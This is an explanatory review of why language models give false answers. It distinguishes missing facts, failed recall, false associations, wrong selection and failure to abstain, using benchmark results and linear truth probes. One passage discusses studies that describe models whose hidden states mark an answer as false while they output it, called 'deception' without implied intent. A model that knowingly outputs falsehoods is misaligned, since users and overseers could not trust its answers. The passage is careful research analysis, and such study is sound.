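# Where false outputs in language models arise: internal representation, choice of answer, or failure to abstain

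## The steps between a question and a false answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Such models answer questions, write computer code and summarise documents, and some of their output is untrue. Researchers often call these errors hallucinations, but they variously use the word for factual mistakes, departures from a source text, faulty reasoning and even replies that admit uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. The plainer term "false output" covers any untrue answer, whatever its cause.

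A language model may give a false answer because it doesn't represent the relevant fact internally, or represents a falsehood instead. Or it may represent enough to avoid the error but give the false answer anyway. *HACK* (2025) follows an earlier taxonomy by Owain Evans and colleagues in separating answers that are factually wrong from answers that conflict with the model's own internal knowledge; a single answer can be both. A failure of representation calls for better training or a better architecture, as *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) argues, while in a failure of expression the model already has the information it needs.

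Descartes held in his *Meditations* (1641) that ideas taken by themselves are never strictly false and that error enters only with judgment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *René Descartes’ Meditations 4-6* (2018) explains that, in his account, judging requires both the intellect, which knows, and the will, which chooses, and that people err when they believe something without sufficient evidence.

### How a model produces an answer

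Suppose a composer named Ilse Marwick spent thirty years in Vienna and died in Bergen, and someone asks a language model, "In which city did Ilse Marwick die?" The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers of computation. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer adds an update to the previous layer's list, so information accumulates with depth, according to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026). A mechanism called attention lets the state at one token draw on the states at earlier tokens, but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the state at the last token after the final layer. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that anything the model has computed at the name "Ilse Marwick" must first reach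 that last token.

Any facts the model has about Marwick are stored in its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in most current models) that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes its hidden states anew for each question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues to describe how a stored fact usually gets from the parameters into the hidden states. Early layers add attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the attribute that the question asks for.

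The model then turns the final hidden state into a word. For each token *v* in its vocabulary, it multiplies the final state *h* by a fixed list of numbers *u*(*v*) for that token. The result, *z*(*v*) = *h* · *u*(*v*), is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The program then picks a token by drawing at random according to these probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. A common alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. The program appends the chosen token to the text and starts again for the next one.

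Suppose "Vienna" gets a logit of 12.0 and "Bergen", the correct city, gets 11.2, and no other token comes close. Softmax then gives Vienna about 69% and Bergen about 31%. From the same hidden state, random sampling outputs Bergen nearly a third of the time, while greedy decoding always outputs Vienna.

All this holds for both a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests. Asked about Marwick, a base model may name a city or write a second quiz question, since both are plausible continuations. During instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues and, in later stages, to produce the kind of answer that people or other AI systems prefer. Developers can also use this training to teach the model to say "I don't know". *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso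 and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google trained the chat version of its Gemma 2 model to decline questions where it lacks the information. Comparing the base and tuned versions of a model therefore helps to show whether instruction tuning has changed what the model represents or how it turns this into an answer.

### Reading and scoring internal states

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the model's hidden states. For example, they might record the hidden states for several thousand true and false statements, then fit a weighted sum of the values in those states that is high for true statements and low for false ones. Such a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two groups, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) treats that success as the standard working test of whether a model has encoded a feature.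 However, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) points out that a probe's success or failure does not establish whether the model uses the property in producing its answer.

Researchers often grade a probe, or any other score, by its AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case, such as a true statement, above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on order, it can be high even when the model gives the same answer every time. For example, a model that must reply YES or NO to statements about composers might have a margin (the difference between the logits of two competing outputs, here YES minus NO) of about 5 for every true statement and about 3 for every false one. The AUROC of this margin is 1, but the model answers YES to everything because its answer changes only at zero and all the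 margins are above zero. The threshold offset is the distance by which a whole set of margins sits to one side of zero. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studies errors of this kind. Psychologists make the same distinction between a judge's sensitivity, the ability to tell two sorts of case apart, and the judge's criterion, a leaning towards one reply.

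Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. A poorly informed model can also be well calibrated, as long as its confidence is low. Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has none. It differs from refusing a harmful request. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe abstention as depending on whether the model has enough information to answer, not on whether the request is appropriate.

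### Five places where the answer can go wrong

In the example of the city where Marwick died, the most familiar fault is a missing fact. The training text may never have mentioned her death, or may have mentioned it too rarely for the model to retain usable information about it. The question still requires a city, so the model outputs one that fits the sentence, such as Salzburg.

In a failed recall, the parameters hold the fact but the question does not bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish this case from a missing fact by giving a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. A model that completes the passage with "Bergen" but gets the plain question wrong has stored the fact and failed to recall it. Kim and colleagues use a looser check. They look for any rewording, instruction or setting for choosing tokens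 that recovers the right answer without adding a hint. Failure on every rewording does not prove that the fact is missing, since another might have worked, so they treat their count of unrecoverable errors as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach.

Vienna is a different kind of mistake from Salzburg. Marwick's name appears with "Vienna" in many texts, and the model may reproduce this association even when it doesn't answer the question. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name occurs so often with Chicago that a model may output Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. To detect such false associations, they block attention from the subject's name and measure how much the next-token probabilities shift. A large shift means that the answer depended on the name, as correct answers also do. The shift is smaller when the model has merely filled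 a gap with a plausible city.

A model may also represent the right answer in its intermediate layers but fail to output it. Suppose the middle layers favour Bergen, the correct answer, over other cities, but the final logits put Vienna 0.8 ahead. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, separate "read", whether the first token of the correct answer can be decoded from the intermediate states, from "write", whether the final logits rank that token first. A wrong selection is a case of read without write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a related notion, hidden knowledge, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A model has hidden knowledge when some score computed from its internal states ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one more often than any score based on its output probabilities does.

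Rewording a question doesn't show whether a false answer came from wrong selection or failed recall, because either fault can disappear when the wording changes. Distinguishing them requires inspecting the model's hidden states for the wording that failed. Even then, the distinction is open to dispute. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparent hidden knowledge consists of stored facts that the model would recall in the right context.

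Lastly, the model may answer despite internal signs that it cannot. Its states mark Marwick's name as unfamiliar and the logit for "I don't know" rises, but "Salzburg" still scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and class it as a failure of control rather than knowledge. They measure it by the margin between the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention.

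| Fault | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model fails to produce "Bergen" even when it continues the passage that reports her death there |
| Failed recall | The model completes that passage correctly but gets the plain question wrong |
| False association | The model outputs "Vienna", and blocking attention from the name "Marwick" shifts its output probabilities strongly |
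| Wrong selection | The intermediate states for this same question favour "Bergen", but the final logits put another city first |
| Failure to abstain | Internal scores set this question apart from those that the model can answer, but it outputs a city |

A single false answer can involve more than one of these faults. A missing fact never produces a false answer on its own, because the model could have abstained. The answer also counts as a failure to abstain only if the model had some signal that it lacked the fact.

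### Questions without an answer, and three senses of "representation"

If a user instead asks in which city Marwick's opera premiered, every city is a wrong answer because she wrote no opera, and better recall would not supply a right one. A model asked about her death can respond well by naming Bergen or, if it lacks the fact, by abstaining. When asked about the opera, it can only abstain or correct the questioner. False premises are one of several sources of such questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also includes questions with unknown answers, too little detail, a subjective element or outdated information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical problems with defects such as a deleted condition, where a model that returns a number may have had to invent what was missing. An unwarranted answer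 can also be true, since a guess about a future event may come true even though the model had no grounds for it.

The claim that a model "represents" what it needs can therefore mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The model may represent the fact itself, that Marwick died in Bergen. Its hidden states may contain a feature that differs between its correct and incorrect answers, and so indicates when an answer is wrong. Or they may contain a feature that indicates the question has no answer, as in the opera example.

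A model may have no record of Marwick's death and still have an internal signal that its answer is unreliable. Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it cannot recall facts about. A signal of the second kind would suggest that "Salzburg" is a guess, but nobody could extract "Bergen" from it. Nor would it show that the question has no answer, since this one does. The fact can also be present without a signal that the answer is wrong. "Bergen" may be decodable from the middle layers while nothing in the hidden states marks "Vienna" as an error.

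A model can store all the relevant facts and still lack any sign that a question is faulty. Kim and colleagues borrow an example from the psychology of language. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built it. Similarly, a model could hold a complete list of Marwick's works, with no opera on it, and still name Vienna when asked where Marwick's opera premiered.

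## Facts that are missing and facts that cannot be recalled

An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish a missing fact from a failed recall, because both count as wrong answers. Calderon and colleagues separate the two by comparing a model's answers across several tasks about the same fact. Their method needs no access to hidden states, so it also works on closed commercial models.

### Five profiles for a fact

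Calderon and colleagues take their facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two items. The first to appear in the text is the subject, and the second is the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. One fact, from the page on the Scottish band Love and Money, is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks who the bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with the other three.

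Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact (stored it in its parameters). In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more tasks test recall without the passage, using a direct and a reverse question, each asked once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in more conversational wording.

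The model answers every item eight times, and a second language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other (for example, no attempt). If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that are neither give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75. A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as knowing the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues measure knowledge both with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that many recent models generate before their final answer. They measure encoding only with thinking turned off, to limit the chance that the model works out the answer from other facts.

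Suppose a model continues the Love and Money passage correctly in two of eight attempts, a grade of 0.25, but answers the question after the passage correctly in seven of eight. The fact counts as encoded because passing either test is enough. Without the passage or thinking, the model passes both direct questions and one reverse question, but on the other reverse question it names the right band in only four of eight attempts. That grade of 0.5 does not exceed the 0.5 cut-off, so the fact does not count as known. If all four grades exceed the cut-off with thinking, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking". Otherwise, it is "recall failure". If the model had passed all four questions without thinking, the profile would have been "direct recall".

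In the other two profiles, the model fails both passage tasks on a fact. The fact is an "encoding failure" if the model also fails the recall questions, and "inference without encoding" if it passes all four with thinking.

### What models store and what they recall

Calderon and colleagues applied this scheme to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, using the 2,150 facts in their WikiProfile benchmark. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models. The Gemma models are small enough to run on a user's own hardware. The number after the name gives their size in billions of parameters.

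| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which were among the strongest models of late 2025, encode 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts even though they have encoded them. Thinking reduces these shares to 11% and 12%. On this evidence, most errors such models make about facts from Wikipedia involve information they have stored.

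Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. Their figures support the first claim but not the second, since Gemma 3 1B directly recalls about 6% of the facts it encodes and Gemma 3 27B about 47%. Recall failures make up a larger share of the 27B model's results mainly because it stores many more facts that it could fail to recall.

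Gemini 3 Pro encodes rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalls them much less often. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. The model encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to limited storage capacity.

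Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail on questions that start from B, and called this the "reversal curse". In the WikiProfile results, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, but both reverse questions for only 74%. When the models choose from four options, this disadvantage disappears, and nine of the 13 models do better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and fail only to produce the answer.

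Success at multiple choice is good evidence that the model has stored the association in at least one direction, which is enough to make its failure on the open question a failure of recall. It doesn't establish much more, because once "Love and Money" appears as an option, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction in which Wikipedia presents the fact, and match the result against the question. It can also eliminate wrong answers such as Friends Again, which the question itself mentions.

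### How well the test separates storage from recall

The definitions themselves widen the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. A hypothetical model with a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. These figures are close to those of the strongest models, even though the hypothetical model recalls facts just as well without the passage as with it.

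Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast on purpose. They argue that one correct reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. A model's results on several questions about one fact also tend to be correlated, so the definitions inflate the gap by less than the imaginary case suggests. The effect is still large, since GPT-5 fails at least one of the four questions for about 35% of the facts it encodes, but fails a direct question for only 17%. In the larger models, 15–30% of the failures involve both directions. In the rest, the model answers both wordings correctly in one direction and fails in the other. So "recall failure" mostly describes facts that a model can retrieve in one direction but not the other. Recall is still a bottleneck under the more lenient count, but the failure rate is about half as high.

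A model may also complete the passage correctly by inferring the answer, without having stored it. The Love and Money passage gives the band's city, its year of formation and the names of the other members, all of which narrow down the likely bassists. To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues had a language model select only answers that the preceding text doesn't reveal, and they turned thinking off. Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, which suggests that the answers are hard to guess from the text, but a larger model is better at guessing. Passages about events later than a model's training data would give a direct estimate of how often it guesses correctly, because it could not have stored the answers.

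The choice of Wikipedia makes high encoding rates likely. Developers probably give it priority in their training data, and all the facts come from the opening summaries of its pages, so even the "rare" facts are ones that somebody thought important enough to put near the top of an article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other kinds of text. A figure of 95–98% is weak evidence of how much these models have retained from sources such as local newspapers or technical manuals.

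The researchers' own checks deal mainly with measurement error. Raising the cut-off as high as 0.99 changes the size of each profile, but encoding stays nearly complete in the strongest models, and more than 10% of facts still need thinking. A GPT-5 grader matched the original Gemini 2.5 Pro grader on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. With eight answers per question, the share of facts above the cut-off is stable to within about half a percentage point. The researchers also reviewed 237 facts on which each of four leading models failed at least one question, and removed 43 that were badly constructed.

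Another of their checks compares the two wordings of each question. None of the 104 statistical tests found a significant difference in how often the models passed. These tests compare overall rates, so rewording could still help with some facts and hurt with others. But they suggest that requiring success on both wordings does not explain the results.

### How thinking brings a fact back

If a model has stored a fact but can't recall it in response to a particular question, further computation on the same question might help. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to generate thinking, thinking recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those they had not encoded. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrinks from nine points to two. These models also become more consistent across their eight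 answers, which more varied guessing alone would not explain. The Gemma models had no such training, and the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This made the models more likely to give at least one correct answer but reduced the number of questions they got right consistently.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can answer with thinking on or off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question in two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. Most of the questions have no steps to work through, yet thinking increased the share of questions answered correctly at least once in every model, and nearly doubled it in one case. Even 100 failed attempts without thinking are therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the model.

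Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the length matters. But meaningless text never helped as much as real thinking, and beyond a certain length, adding more of it made the results worse.

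The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model generates while thinking. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its list, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, and it answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it answered with the seventh king. Across both question sets, supplying such facts without thinking recovered most of the benefit.

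The example also shows how hard it is to separate recall from inference. A model that lists nine kings and then names the next may be counting along a stored sequence, without having stored "Birendra was the tenth king" as a separate fact. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps recall, because their facts need no chain of deductions and because thinking helps far more with encoded facts than with unencoded ones. They are probably right about most of their cases. But a model that has not encoded the target fact may also lack the related facts, as they point out, so the difference in recovery rates doesn't rule out inference.

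False statements in a model's thinking can also lead to false answers. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the thinking texts whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty could explain the gap, since hard questions could produce both false statements and false answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared texts for the same question.

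How much a model recalls also depends on how its developers trained it to reason. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. They concluded that the models do not by default generate the reasoning that best retrieves stored facts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved retrieval.

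### When a model recalls both facts but combines them wrongly

A model can answer two simple questions correctly and still fail on a question that depends on both. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Both fit the rest of the description, but Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

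In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. They use "probes" to mean these yes-or-no questions, not classifiers that read hidden states.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a low level of thinking, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of these cases (60.66%), it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. Across the eight combinations of model and thinking level that Hu and colleagues tested, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. The highest share was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made only 92 errors in that setting. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, Claude's errors fell from 699 to five, and six of the eight settings produced none. The models can evidently compare two people when the prompt contains the relevant facts.

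The 60.66% figure probably overstates how often Claude had both facts available. A model that knew one fact and guessed the other at random would get both questions right as often as it got only one right. Claude answered exactly one correctly in 266 of its errors, so lucky guesses could account for many of the 424 errors where it answered both correctly, but not all.

Hu and colleagues blame associations that are frequent in the training text. In their mathematical model, a prompt activates two competing paths, each consisting of a cue and the relation it calls up. The odds of the wrong answer against the right one are then at least roughly

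(frequency of the misleading path / frequency of the correct path) × (confidence of the misleading path / confidence of the correct path)

where a path's confidence is the probability that it leads to its own answer. If the misleading path is more frequent and at least as confident, the wrong answer wins. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two paths. Most of the argument rests on this assumption, because a clause such as "never received the Nobel Prize" is exactly what ought to shift it. The researchers present the assumption as a simplification, and they did not measure how often any association occurs in the training data. A simple preference for famous names is not the explanation, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

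Models made similar errors on a set of 500 everyday questions in which the prompt supplies the decisive information. In one example, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. Failure to recall an obscure fact can't explain these mistakes.

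The scientist questions are harder to classify. The fact about Einstein's prize may never have reached the hidden states while the model was choosing between the two names, or it may have reached them but been outweighed by a stronger association. Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and leave open which of these happened. Their results also qualify what Calderon and colleagues found with multiple choice. Picking the right answer from a list is easy when the wrong options fit the question badly, but much harder when they fit all but one clause.

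### Between storage and the choice of an answer

Whether a recall failure is a fault of representation depends on where a fact must be to count as represented. The same parameters store the link between Bobby Paterson and the band Love and Money, whichever of the two a user asks about. If storing the fact in the parameters is enough, every recall failure is a fault of output, because the model has the fact but answers with something else. If the fact must be in the hidden states for the question at hand, a model that fails to retrieve it has failed to represent it.

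The second reading is the better guide to where an error arises, because the final step uses only the last hidden state. If nothing in that state favours the right band, a better rule for choosing among the candidates won't produce it. A genuine failure of retrieval therefore doesn't fit well with the idea that a model represents the truth and then picks a falsehood.

WikiProfile cannot show how many of its recall failures are of this kind, because Calderon and colleagues observe only answers. A model that retrieved "Love and Money" but chose another band would get the same profile as one that never retrieved the name.

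Thinking makes it even harder to separate errors of representation from errors of output. Each king that a model lists becomes part of the text from which it computes its next hidden states, so its outputs change what it represents later. A correct list can help the model recall a name that it did not recall from the question alone. If the model lists a wrong king early on, that error becomes a false premise for the rest of its reasoning and its final answer.

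## Evidence that hidden states distinguish true from false answers

A model that gives a false answer may still have computed something that marks the answer as false. Researchers can't see this in the output, so they look for it in the hidden states with a truth probe, which is trained to separate true answers or statements from false ones.

### How to build a truth probe

Researchers ask the model questions whose answers they know and label each of its answers as correct or incorrect. (Some instead write true and false statements and have the model read them.) For each answer, they then record the hidden state at one chosen layer and one chosen token, such as the last token of the answer. Each hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, which they pair with the answer's label.

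The probe turns such a list, *h*, into a probability that the answer is correct:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of zero becoming 0.5. Most researchers fit the probe with logistic regression, which searches for the *w* and *b* that best give high probabilities to answers labeled correct and low probabilities to those labeled incorrect. The language model's own parameters don't change during fitting.

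Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Three correct answers have the states (2, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 3), and three incorrect ones have (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Neither number separates the groups on its own, because both groups include a state with 2 as its first number and a state with 2 as its second. A simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average incorrect state from the average correct one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found this about as accurate as logistic regression. Here it gives *w* = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), and setting *b* to −5.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The correct answers then score above zero (0.5, 3.5 and 3.5) and the incorrect ones below it (−4.5, −1.5 and −1.5).

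The real test uses answers to new questions, which played no part in the fitting:

| New answer | Hidden state | Score | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Correct | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Incorrect | (1, 1) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Incorrect | (1, 4) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies only two of the four answers correctly.

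Probes are tested on held-out questions because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by coincidence. It could also learn facts from the labels instead of reading them from the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed test questions from the training data. For questions about marriages, they also ensured that no one who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other.

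A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, but they may not contain the right answer itself.

### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a probe that needs no labels. They turned each yes–no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", so that exactly one of them is true. The probe gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training looks for weights that minimise

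[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term of the probe's loss penalises probabilities for "Yes" and "No" that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.

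Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' outputs 62.8%. Moving the cut-off so that each reply came out equally often raised the outputs' accuracy to 67.2%, so about half of the original difference came from a bias towards one reply. In another test, the prompt contained questions with wrong answers before the real question. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

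Burns and colleagues presented these results as a first step towards discovering what a model knows independently of what it outputs. Several of their tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, have little to do with stored facts. Their method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so they used whichever reading gave the higher test accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites a later demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues that the method can pick up a prominent feature of the text other than knowledge.

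In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained it on hidden states from OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, using labelled statements on five topics, and tested it on a sixth. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that the network was highly accurate but failed on statements containing "not". *LUMOS* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and choosing the one with the highest score.

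Marks and Tegmark studied very simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They plotted the hidden states of Llama 2 models along the two directions in which the states varied most, and true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. True and false statements also separated when they had the form "The city of Paris is not in …". The most likely ending makes such a statement false, and truth was negatively correlated with probability (−0.63), so the separation did not merely reflect how likely the text was.

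Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that the models were very likely to classify correctly. Their result therefore concerns how a model represents truth when it has learned the relevant fact, and does not show what its hidden states contain when it gets an answer wrong.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

By 2023, several groups had found that probes of a model's hidden states were slightly more accurate than its outputs, and some compared the difference to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues asked whether that comparison was fair. They distinguished three patterns, each of which could make a probe more accurate on average.

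Suppose a model must answer yes or no to "Did Ilse Marwick die in Vienna?", and its output assigns a 95% probability to "yes", which is wrong. If the probe assigns 55% to "no", Liu and colleagues call the disagreement "confabulation", because the output is confident while the probe is uncertain. If the probe assigns 95% to "no", they call it "deception", a term they borrow from earlier work without attributing any intention to the model. Heterogeneity is a pattern across many questions. The probe might be more accurate on questions about places and the output on questions about dates, and the probe would then be more accurate overall if the dataset contained more questions about places.

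Linear probes were trained on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three datasets. BoolQ contains yes–no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, each reduced to one right and one wrong option, and CREAK contains true and false claims. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, where that was higher than the probe's.

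| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the probe's advantage largely to better calibration, though they don't quantify how much. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its outputs were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Calibration can affect accuracy because a correct answer counts the same whether the probe gives it a probability of 55% or 95%. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and output rarely contradicted each other confidently, and on BoolQ the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

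Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. The model's outputs on CREAK were close to chance. Either a strong bias towards "true" or "false" or a badly worded prompt would have this effect. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and think better ones probably exist, especially for CREAK.

The comparison also favours the probe because the probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the model answers without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its outputs were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. Averaging the probe's predictions with the model's helped most on SciQ, so the outputs there drew on information that the linear probe had missed. On this evidence, a probe's higher accuracy rarely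 means that the model represents the truth clearly and outputs a falsehood.

### A signal at the answer itself

Liu and colleagues had models choose between two given replies. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models write their own answers and examined where in the text a probe works best. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They counted every error as a hallucination, including biased answers and failures of reasoning.

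Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the "exact answer tokens", the part of the reply that determines whether it is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", this part is "Hartford". They located these tokens by searching the reply for the known answer where possible, and otherwise had a language model extract them.

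More than a dozen scores computed from the outputs alone serve as a comparison. Some are based on the logits or probabilities of the answer's tokens, such as the lowest or the average. Another is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The next table gives AUROCs for three of the datasets. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, Winobias contains questions about which of two professions a "he" or "she" refers to, and Math contains short word problems. The first column of figures shows the AUROC of the best output score for each dataset.

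| Tuned model and dataset | Best output score | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token of reply | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
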